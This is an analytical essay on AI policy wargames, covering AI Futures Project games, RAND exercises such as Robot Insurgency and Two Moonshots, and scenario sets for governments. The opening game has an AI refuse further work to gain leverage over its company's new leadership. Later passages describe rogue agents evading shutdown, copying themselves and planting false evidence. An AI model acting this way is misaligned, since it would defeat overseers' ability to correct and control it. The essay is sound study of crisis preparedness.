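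In a third game, the American AI refused to do further capabilities work until its company put people it trusted in charge. The Trump administration had taken over the company, and the AI, whose goals largely matched its written specification, doubted that the new leadership shared those goals. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The AI had the leverage that China lacked in the other game, because the company couldn't advance without it. One player thought the game was unrealistic because it started from an optimistic mixture of values. Still, it illustrates a problem for a leader that even good alignment research might not solve. If developers align an AI with a set of principles and a government then seizes the company, the AI may follow those principles instead of the government's orders.

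### More than 30 games and no tally

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. It has published no tally of how the games ended, only rough indications of frequency:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Always |
| The game ends with somebody developing superintelligence | Most games |
| Governments let the leading company take power | Sometimes |
| The AI is misaligned | Sometimes |
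| The AI follows human intentions | Sometimes |
| China invades Taiwan | Sometimes |
| A third world war | A few games |

The description of The Win-Win Podcast's interview with Kokotajlo, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), adds that many of the games end with one person taking over the world. It doesn't give a count either, but it does mean that everyone else can lose to a person as well as to a misaligned AI.

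A count of AI takeovers wouldn't be very informative without the dice rolls. In a hypothetical set of 30 games where the AI was misaligned in 20 and took over in 15 of those, the 20 would reflect the odds the organisers had chosen, and the 15 out of 20 would give some indication of how well the players coped, at least in the facilitators' judgement. Without such figures, outsiders hear mainly about the games somebody found worth retelling, and the AIs that refused to build successors may be famous among players because they were unusual.

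Other groups run the exercise too, so even the total number of runs is uncertain. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran it once unchanged and then adapted it for animal advocates. Its report, *AGI animals wargame*, describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025 in which 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds over three hours. American companies built AGI after the second round. A pause agreement soon collapsed, and by the last turn the United States and China were close to a world war. The report doesn't mention any AI pursuing goals of its own. All of the group's runs moved towards conflict between the two countries, which suggests that the race can dominate a game even when the players came to discuss animals. *AGI animals wargame* warns that the results were limited by the participants' ability to think like their characters.

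The AI Futures Project also used tabletop exercises when it prepared *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2040*, the exercises were one influence alongside conversations with experts and policymakers. Because the exercise takes its starting position and pace from *AI 2027*, a later scenario that agrees with what happened in the games does not independently confirm the games or *AI 2027*.

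The team wanted far more people to play, so it sought a developer for an online version in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. This version might eventually reach millions, with language models playing the other characters so that nobody from the team had to facilitate. It could also record every roll and ending, which would make games much easier to compare. A volunteer asked whether there was a full write-up of the existing exercise, because the AI 2027 summary contained "precious little mechanical information".

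### Can a person play a superintelligence?

Adler raises an objection to having a human play the AI, writing that "I'm not actually a superintelligence". He expects that a real one would make better plans than any of his, and that the AI in the story should soon be smarter than he is. He answers that the role starts with an easy job, rolling dice, which doesn't require superintelligence yet. This is a fair answer for the opening rounds, when the AI is an outstanding programmer but not necessarily a great strategist, though it doesn't address the later rounds.

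His concession suggests a better defence. If a real superintelligence would plan better than a person, humans who lose to a person playing one would probably have lost to a real one too. A human win shows much less, since a better plan might have defeated them. The American-led pause is partly an exception, because the humans won by stopping development, which made the AI player's limitations matter less.

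The defence works only if the AI's powers are realistic. When the player announces an attempt to hack a data centre or charm a president, somebody has to decide whether it succeeds. If the group is too generous, a person with ordinary plans can win with abilities no real AI would have. The participant in the two variants wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. A human player can therefore make the AI too weak by planning poorly, or too strong if the other players believe whatever it says it can do.

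One person also has to play a huge number of AIs. Copies of the same model can pursue different goals if their operators give them different instructions, and a critic of the Optimal China game expected the real world to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. The AI player did often have AIs with different system prompts come into conflict. But a player who wants all the copies to cooperate can just decide that they do. Real copies would have to communicate, perhaps while people were watching. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, this need to communicate gives the humans their first advantage over Agent-4.

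A game in Washington shows how much the outcome can depend on players' beliefs about superintelligence. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. One of them recalls in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* that the AI went rogue so openly that everyone noticed. The humans then shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, going further than the committee in AI 2027's race ending would. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, the players concluded that they had lost, because they largely agreed that this AI would outmanoeuvre everybody and expand its power through hacking, social engineering or some method they would never think of.

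The group didn't play out that last step. It declared defeat based on its opinion of what a hidden superintelligence could do, and a group that doubted the AI could rebuild from a few computers might have declared victory. The slow shutdown is more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing what an AI smarter than any of the players could do. Even governments that agree to act may need months to find and disconnect every machine, and an AI may be able to copy itself elsewhere in much less time.

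The shutdown also removed every other AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one, while the humans behaved as if they had plenty of time to build safer systems. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* suggests that those other AIs could have helped, but perhaps only if people let them act at superhuman speed without waiting for simple orders. People would then be defending themselves against one AI by handing power to others, whose goals they might not know either. If they could never be sure that no rogue AI was hiding, they might feel obliged to keep building stronger AIs indefinitely.

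## RAND's Two Moonshots exercise: racing China with alignment left to the players' judgement

In RAND's Two Moonshots, the players are senior American officials advising the president on a race with China to build AGI. Nobody plays the AI, so no player knows what it wants, whereas at least one player does in the AI Futures Project's exercise. RAND's summary of the scenario gives the players no information about whether either country's AI is aligned. Safety appears there only as something the players weighed for themselves, and the importance they gave it shaped what they wanted to do about China.

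### The Day After format

Two Moonshots belongs to RAND's Day After AGI series, which is named after "The Day After", an older method that RAND used to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later use of the method, in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary information-warfare crisis. These exercises mostly dealt with what a hostile government might do with its weapons. An AGI might also fail to do what its owner wants, and the designers of each scenario decide whether to include that possibility.

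Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* why RAND rehearses crises. They think AGI's effects are so large and uncertain that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. It is more likely to improvise after particular incidents, so they use the games to learn what officials would wish they had prepared. After each game they ask which issues the players struggled to understand, what capabilities they wanted, and what "playbooks" (ready-made plans) they needed, but not whether the players' decisions would have worked.

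A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, whom RAND picks for their careers and expertise. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the players discuss options from their fictional staffs before recommending one. Each player speaks for a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate whoever runs it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

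The exercise has two turns, and the designers write both beforehand. The second usually makes the crisis worse. Players then look back at the advice they gave in the first turn, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. The second turn does not depend on what players recommended in the first, so a player who advises racing at full speed never finds out whether it ends in disaster, whereas in Intelligence Rising the same decision would lead to a safety roll.

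Two hours is also very short. Even without briefings, 16 players would have an average of seven and a half minutes each to speak. But short sessions are easy to repeat with different people. Rich Girven of RAND said the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. These took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

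Several of the scenarios are about how people use AI or how it affects the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption. In nearly all of those games, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of people out of work too fast for existing safety nets to cope.

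*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes RAND Europe's use of the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. There, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In this scenario the government has lost control of who uses its AI, which is a different problem from an AI with goals of its own. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, uncontrolled AI agents are the threat by design.

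### China's programme and an American company's claim

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the game. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

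The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Governments set deadlines they can't meet, and a company that wants public support has a reason to exaggerate. Either would make the race look closer to its end than it is. Players therefore wanted the government to understand frontier AI much better, both at home and abroad, and to have an agreed way of working with the companies that build it. Girven lists credible technical verification and rapid analysis of AI threats among the needs that came up across the six runs.

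This kind of verification could still miss misalignment. Government testers could confirm that the company has AGI by giving the model difficult work and checking the results. But, as with Agent-4, good behaviour in tests wouldn't show that the model was aligned, so the government might still not know whether it was safe to use.

Players also discussed what was holding the AI companies back, and often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations. They saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would all make American AI more capable without making it easier to control. The classified data could even make control harder, because a misaligned model trained on it might learn government secrets that would help it resist a shutdown.

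The second turn also changes who is ahead. If both claims are true, the United States already has AGI and China may still be most of a year away. The president's advisers may therefore have more time to test the new system than OpenBrain's committee, which had a lead of only two months when it voted on Agent-4. The company has also just given the advisers some leverage, since they could make their support conditional on those tests. But the game ends once the players give their advice, so nobody learns whether the company would have agreed or what the tests would have shown.

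### What divided the players

Players disagreed mainly about which danger mattered more. Those who were more concerned about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente, or working understanding, with China for the sake of people's long-term security.

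JD Vance's reply to Ross Douthat belongs with the first group. A player in that group doesn't have to think AI is safe, since racing can look like the better choice even to someone who sees a real risk of misalignment.

Predd and colleagues say that these judgements motivated players' recommendations. That is plausible, but players' existing preferences could also have shaped their judgements. Someone who arrived convinced that America must beat China might have played down the danger from AI because it was inconvenient. RAND's summary also omits how many players took each side and whether anyone switched after the second turn. It shows that experienced people given the same facts disagreed in this way, but not which view would prevail in a real committee.

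Anyone who treats safety and competition as alternatives also assumes, as OpenBrain's committee did, that Beijing would control the AGI it built. That is doubtful, because a crash programme to finish within 12 months would leave little time for alignment research. If China's AGI seemed likely to be misaligned, a player who cared only about safety might want to hold back China's programme, by sabotage as a last resort, and one who cared only about American power would have a reason to help Chinese researchers with safety.

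Another player might want to race for the sake of safety, as some readers of AI 2027 did, but Two Moonshots ends too early to show whether the leader would stop and use its lead for testing. The proposed entente is equally untested because every player is on the American side. They can agree on an offer to China fairly easily when nobody is there to accept, reject or cheat on it. In exercises where somebody does play China, agreements have ranged from a pause that held to treaties that teams secretly broke.

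Joel Predd and Matt Chessen, two of the people behind Two Moonshots, later worked on *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), which tries to bring the camps together. The paper argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems, and relations between the competing powers stay stable enough for anyone to achieve this. On this view, those who worry only about China and those who worry only about AI each neglect something their own goal depends on. The paper doesn't settle the president's immediate problem, though, because a measure that protects America's lead may still make the AI harder to control.

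### First-mover advantage and short timelines

Players also disagreed about how much it mattered to build AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Players who believed more strongly in such an advantage gave more serious thought to steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

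Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (reported in The Washington Times, 2025). It might, for instance, find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences so well that the enemy couldn't retaliate in kind. This is an extreme example of what being first could mean, and anyone who expects it will see second place as close to defeat.

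This belief also affects how much misalignment risk a player should accept. In the opening section's invented example, winning with an aligned AI was worth 100, and a joint slowdown had an expected value of 76. If being first is worth less, the risk at which racing stops being the better choice falls quickly:

| Value of winning with an aligned AI | Racing beats a joint slowdown if the risk of misalignment is below |
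|---|---|
| 100 | 24% |
| 90 | About 16% |
| 80 | 5% |

Two advisers could therefore agree that the AI has a 15% chance of being misaligned and still give opposite advice, because one values victory at 100 and the other at 80. Research on whether AGI's advantages last might end that disagreement, but more research on alignment wouldn't.

Short timelines had the same effect. Players' recommendations depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require only human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others stress how rapidly the AI could become superhuman. The government might have years to decide how to respond to the company's announcement under the first kind of definition, but only weeks under the second. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive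 response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

A shortage of time makes seeking an agreement less attractive, even to a player worried about misalignment. If the risk of misalignment is 30%, with the same invented payoffs, racing is worth 70 and a joint slowdown 76, so the player would prefer an agreement. But if America stops work during the talks and they fail, China wins the race, an outcome worth only 28 to America. Trying for an agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 87.5%. A player who thinks that diplomats need a year and have three months will probably choose to race. If America could keep working during the talks, it would lose less if they failed, and a much smaller chance of success would be enough.

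The same lack of time is also a reason for caution. If AGI could become superhuman in weeks, a mistake in its training could do great damage before anyone noticed. A hurried government would also bypass the arguments between departments in which somebody might ask for more testing. In Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage mostly chose to hurry rather than to check for mistakes.

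Abraham and colleagues conclude from their prisoner's dilemma model that countries will still have reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. The six runs suggest that such coordination is far off. Officials on a single American committee couldn't agree on how serious the risks were, even with the same briefing, and two rival governments would find it harder to agree.

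### Cyber Surprise

China has only a plan in Two Moonshots, but in Cyber Surprise, another of RAND's scenarios, it suddenly fields an AI that is better at cyber operations than anything the United States has. The players are then advising the country that is behind, and the first-mover advantage that Mitre described is an immediate problem.

RAND brought a "cyber surprise" exercise to a May 2026 retreat in California on securing American leadership in AI. Sunnylands, which hosted the retreat, says the participants included senior national security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff from both parties, and leaders of several AI companies. The exercise left people worried about how fast capabilities were advancing and whether existing systems could keep up. Sunnylands doesn't report anyone asking whether the owners of a powerful cyber AI could control it, but the talks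 were off the record, so someone may well have asked.

The answer affects whether the United States should retaliate. If Beijing ordered its AI into American networks, a threat of retaliation might persuade it to call the AI off. If the AI went beyond its orders, Beijing might be unable to stop it, and retaliation could alienate the people who know most about how it works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that retaliation is worth 50 to the United States if the attack was deliberate and −200 if China has lost control. A 20% chance of lost control would then reduce the expected benefit to zero.

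American officials would have little time to find out which it was. An AI that can break into thousands of systems at once is most useful if it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step, so even its owners may not know exactly what it has done. A Chinese denial could therefore be honest but wrong.

A surprise of this kind would also put pressure on American AI companies, because the obvious response to a superior Chinese system is to release the best American one for defence as soon as possible, with less testing than its developers would like. Officials who never ask whether China controls its AI may also fail to ask whether American AI is under control.

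## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise: officials facing AI agents nobody controls

Players in Two Moonshots had to judge whether AI might escape its owners, but in Robot Insurgency, another scenario in RAND's Day After AGI series, it already has. The players advise the president on a deadly cyberattack. At first, their hardest problem is how to treat China when they don't know who is to blame. Halfway through, they learn that AI agents (AIs that carry out long tasks on their own) were responsible and that nobody controls them.

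### The scenario and the players

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits American machines that depend on computers, including self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. The government is considering whether to take military action against states that might be responsible and whether to shut down digital systems.

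The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to autonomous AI agents, which have since spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Smith and colleagues say they emphasized loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, though they admit it is unclear how it would come about. They also expected the scenario to be relevant to AI-enabled cyberattacks in general, since a rogue AI would have to act through computer networks at first.

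The agents are out of control, but they may not be misaligned in the usual sense. They could be pursuing goals they picked up by accident in training, or following the instructions of someone who can no longer call them back.

Each run had different players:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
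| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run consisted mostly of junior analysts. Because the groups' backgrounds differed, a point on which all four agreed is unlikely to reflect the views of only one profession. But RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and for analysts who already knew the subject, so the players had thought about AI more than most of a real cabinet would have. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs.

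### China, terrorists or an AI?

All four groups argued about who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop Beijing from moving in other important places, such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

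The United States could hardly do all of these at once. Containing an AI that spreads worldwide requires both countries to cooperate, because agents that survive in Chinese data centres could return to American ones. But if American forces rushed towards Taiwan, Beijing would probably conclude that war was coming and be unwilling to tell Americans which Chinese networks were infected.

The opposite mistake is dangerous too. If China had launched the attack to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan, a joint investigation would give China more time. American officials might also tell Beijing which of their systems it had broken.

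An example with invented numbers shows why players put so much weight on attribution, which means working out who is behind an attack. Suppose the culprit is either China or a rogue AI, and the president has three options:

| Response | Value if China attacked | Value if a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 60 | 0 |
| Cooperate with China | 10 | 80 |
| Take only defensive steps for now | 40 | 50 |

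Cooperating is best if the president thinks there is less than a 50% chance that China did it, and mobilising is best above about 71%. Between those probabilities, staying on the defensive and continuing to investigate is best. At even odds, the best choice has an expected value of 45. If investigators could name the culprit before the president had to choose, the expected value would rise to 70.

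Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if the action was itself disruptive. This gave them a reason to hurry, although another kind of uncertainty gave them a reason to wait. If fear of another attack lowers both values in the table's bottom row by 10, waiting is never the best choice. The president should then switch straight from cooperation to mobilisation once the chance that China did it passes about 62%, so a small change in the intelligence could lead the president to treat China as an enemy instead of a partner.

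Players wanted to be able to identify the agents' origin or owner, and also to tell whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Knowing who owned the agents might not be enough to establish intent. If a Chinese company had built them and then lost control, the evidence would point to China even though nobody there had ordered an attack, and a government that stopped investigating once it had traced the agents to China would treat an accident as an act of war.

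The agents might also leave false evidence. In AI 2027's race ending, the AIs gain power partly by persuading each government that the other is building terrifying weapons, and agents here could use a similar tactic to prevent a joint response. Robot Insurgency avoids this difficulty by giving players a confirmed answer within a week, in the second turn. A real president might still have only conflicting assessments by then and would have to choose without that certainty.

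### What players would do in any case

Players looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military systems such as command and communications. They also wanted to isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving cars.

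Officials could still regret some of these steps. Isolating a data centre cuts off every business and hospital that relies on it, and players said they didn't know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society. Beijing might also mistake a sudden effort to protect military communications for preparation for war. But these steps would be easier to reverse than a mobilisation, and they would give investigators time.

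The government could also take some of these steps years before any attack. Stronger defences for power and water systems would help against Chinese hackers, criminals and rogue AIs, so officials wouldn't first have to agree on how likely misalignment is. Two Moonshots suggests they would struggle to agree on this.

### What they found they lacked

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the agents had already spread so far. Most of what the players wished they had would need to be in place before the crisis.

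Tracing the attack would require studying the AI itself. Players wanted the government to capture versions of the agents and analyse them quickly, to learn where they came from and how to stop them. They weren't sure how to organise this. Most of the experts work for private companies, and the government would have to rely on the owners of affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing. Some suggested a standing partnership with AI companies. That could be awkward if one of those companies had built the agents, since the company best able to help would also have the most to hide.

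All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Turning everything off would itself cause enormous damage, so they wanted to know which machines were most dangerous. To find out, the government would need to know what systems the country has and work at short notice with the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. Players also suggested building physical off switches into machines, because an agent that controls a robot's software might ignore an electronic command. Two groups discussed how such switches might have been introduced before the crisis and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

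Players didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, in case the originals couldn't be recovered. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too. Almost every plan involved talking to companies, allies or the public, and the agents could have been listening or altering the messages.

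In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. A pulse would destroy some of the systems the players were trying to save, and copies of the agents in other countries would survive.

Players also found it hard to choose a response without knowing the agents' aims, and they asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI and how to communicate with one. A threat or an offer works only if the AI cares about what it stands to lose or gain. Agents that seize factories might be trying to make something, to protect themselves from shutdown, or to complete a task that somebody gave them. In the last case, whoever assigned the task might know how to end it. Nobody plays the agents in this exercise,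 so players couldn't test a theory about their aims by making an offer and seeing what happened.

All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that was in use before the crisis, so that both governments would already understand the danger. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while America was busy. These aims conflict to some extent, even when everyone knows that China is not responsible for the crisis. An American official might have to ask Beijing for help and warn it away from Taiwan on the same day. Only Americans were in the room, so nobody could say how China would react to that.

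Some players in every run argued that defending against AI cyberattacks would require more AI. They wanted a plan to continue research and development during an attack so the country could quickly produce AI-driven defences. They may well be right, since human defenders could be too slow. But the government would then rush out new AI systems before anyone understood why it couldn't control the existing ones. If the agents had escaped because of a common flaw in training, the defensive systems might have it too.

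Two groups discussed what the government should tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Players in both groups agreed that the government needed a message, but not on what it should ask people to do.

These requests show what informed people find they lack in such a crisis, but not that having it would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players a way to trace the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original four would give a better idea of what is worth buying.

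### Nobody has to give up a lead

Robot Insurgency doesn't present the agents as America's most valuable AI, and no player gains by keeping them running, so none argues for it. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain could lose its lead over China by stopping Agent-4. The players' agreement that the agents must be stopped is therefore weak evidence about whether the same people would stop an AI they depended on.

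The exercise also begins too late for that decision, because the agents are already loose when the players meet. Somebody must have built them and may have ignored warnings about them. Discussing afterwards how to prevent the crisis doesn't put the players under the same pressure, since it is easy to recommend caution to somebody else once you know the result.

RAND could bring the race back into the exercise by telling players in the second turn that the agents are copies of the leading American company's newest model, that the Pentagon uses the same model for its own cyberdefence, and that China is two months behind. Stopping the agents might then mean switching off the model everywhere. Some players would probably still want to do this, but others might ask for closer monitoring instead. Cooperating with China would also be riskier, because Chinese engineers might need technical details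 of America's best AI to find copies of it on their networks.

### Three exercises in Europe

Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced something closer to this choice in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues reported in July 2026. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the exercises, drawing on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In the scenario, the government has to stop criminals from misusing FlowGPT, and it has also funded the company behind FlowGPT with public money.

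That gave the officials a reason to protect the company. Acting against it would mean admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, and accepting the political and economic harm of turning against a strategic asset. RAND's American players never had to weigh such consequences in Robot Insurgency.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Until then, the government could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's maker, the national champion. Now, if the government makes the company restrict access, the criminals can switch to the other model, and the company loses business for little benefit. Leaders in an AI race make much the same argument against slowing down alone.

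Officials suggested protecting critical infrastructure with measures such as limiting who could use the AI model and staging mock attacks on important systems. They discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. They had no agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They found that international cooperation was necessary but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

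The exercises produced no direct findings on loss of control, because FlowGPT's danger comes from the people using it. Their most relevant result is that the officials had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves and had to depend on the developer's voluntary, possibly biased account of its risks. A misaligned model would make this worse, since even an honest developer might not know what was wrong. The officials wanted independent technical experts in government, and saw public funding and procurement as ways to make companies share more information.

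The American players also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI for itself. Officials from several countries, dealing with different crises, reached similar conclusions, which is encouraging. But both sets of exercises used RAND's method, which gives players a problem they can't yet solve to find out what would have helped. Players are likely to ask for more expertise in almost any exercise of this kind.

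### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military and claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

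*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of their account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

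CNN based this on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war", but China might have answered a boarding with nothing more than a protest. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, adds that CNN also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

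The chatbot made an error, an analyst passed it on, and people were able to stop what followed, so the incident involved neither misalignment nor loss of control. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that it happened under direct human supervision, and criticizes the technology industry for worrying about rogue AI while neglecting a danger that has already appeared. He is right that a government can stumble towards war because of an error by an AI that has no aims of its own. But that doesn't make rogue AI less likely, and checking a chatbot's sources would do little to contain agents like those in Robot Insurgency.

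It also differed from the problem RAND's players faced in the first turn, which was a real attack by an unknown attacker. In the Middle East there had been no attack, and the military knew whose ship it was but was wrong about what was on board. What came next was similar. American officials prepared to use force against China because of a mistaken explanation, and they changed course only because somebody checked the evidence.

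Investigators trying to trace a massive cyberattack within hours would probably use AI to sort through the data, and the AI could name the wrong country in a report that looked as professional as a correct one. With 26 people dead and more attacks possible, officials might also be less willing to wait for someone to check the original intelligence. A tool for rapid attribution could therefore make the players' problem worse unless the government had a separate way to verify the tool's answers.

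Chinese commentators used the episode to argue for cooperation. In the state-run newspaper Global Times, Feng quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who calls Chinese-American cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for managing crises. Shen says it needn't involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The proposal resembles the back channel that all four of RAND's groups wanted, and it is modest, since neither country would have to slow its AI development. But an expert's comments in a state newspaper are only weak evidence of how Beijing would behave in an emergency.

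### When the AI acts without orders

Another story from the same month is closer to Robot Insurgency. On the second day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) argues that this raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems taking hostile action without a political decision to do so. RAND's players had confronted that prospect in a game more than a year earlier. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed cases of their models unexpectedly breaking into other companies' networks during routine internal testing.

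The damage was nothing like that in RAND's scenario, and the public knew whose model it was. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion. If the model had entered Chinese government servers instead, Beijing would have faced the players' attribution problem from the other side. It would have had to decide whether an American AI had acted alone, perhaps with little evidence beyond the assurances of an American company and the American government.

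RAND's players, who always represent the United States, practise deciding whether to believe that China is innocent, but they never have to convince China of American innocence. A session in which an American AI had broken into Chinese systems, with someone playing Beijing, would let them test whether they could persuade China through the back channel they asked for.

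## Scenario sets for governments, with loss of control as one future among several

Robot Insurgency's players had to deal with AI that had already escaped. Governments also have to plan for futures in which AI stalls, stays under control or belongs to a rival, and three groups of researchers have written sets of scenarios to help them. AI 2027 follows a single path until it branches at one vote, but these sets cover very different futures, and people lose control of AI in only a few of them.

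### How the sets divide up the future

*AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), written by Cass-Beggs and da Mota for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes five possible worlds in 2030. In March 2025, the centre and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants had received the scenarios in a background paper beforehand, so they were mostly responding to futures that somebody else had chosen.

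The Canadian set has three variables: how fast AI improves (five levels), whether people can control it (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, a few or one). Of the 30 possible combinations, Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect.

| Future | What happens by 2030 | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved since 2026, but far more people use it | Its users |
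| Precarious Precipice | AI is just short of AGI and could leap ahead at any time | Mostly its users |
| Hypercompetition | Rival companies or states each have a superintelligence | Its owners |
| Hyperpower | One company or state has the only superintelligence | Its owner |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences pursue their own goals | Nobody |

Four researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote the set Advanced AI: Possible Futures between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG's *The future of AI*, the online version, has five scenarios with two endings each:

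| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter: modest, cheap AI spreads and people adapt | Decentralised mayhem: freely downloadable models cause a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | The agent economy: AI agents change office work, and users can choose between suppliers | Silicon blackmail: a few American companies put pressure on Europe |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: a treaty lets licensed companies build very advanced AI safely | Unstable pause: safety research lags and an agreement starts to give way |
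| Arms race | Hot war: America and China fight over Taiwan | Multipolar world: America, China and Europe keep an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: superintelligent AI runs a prosperous world | Loss of control: AIs take power from people |

CFG started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One asks whether anybody knows how to align an AI too advanced for people to judge its work, and another whether Washington and Beijing have both launched huge projects to win the race. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with the help of 20 outside experts. For readers, they summarized the differences between the scenarios with two variables: whether AI speeds up its own development, and whether one actor dominates it.

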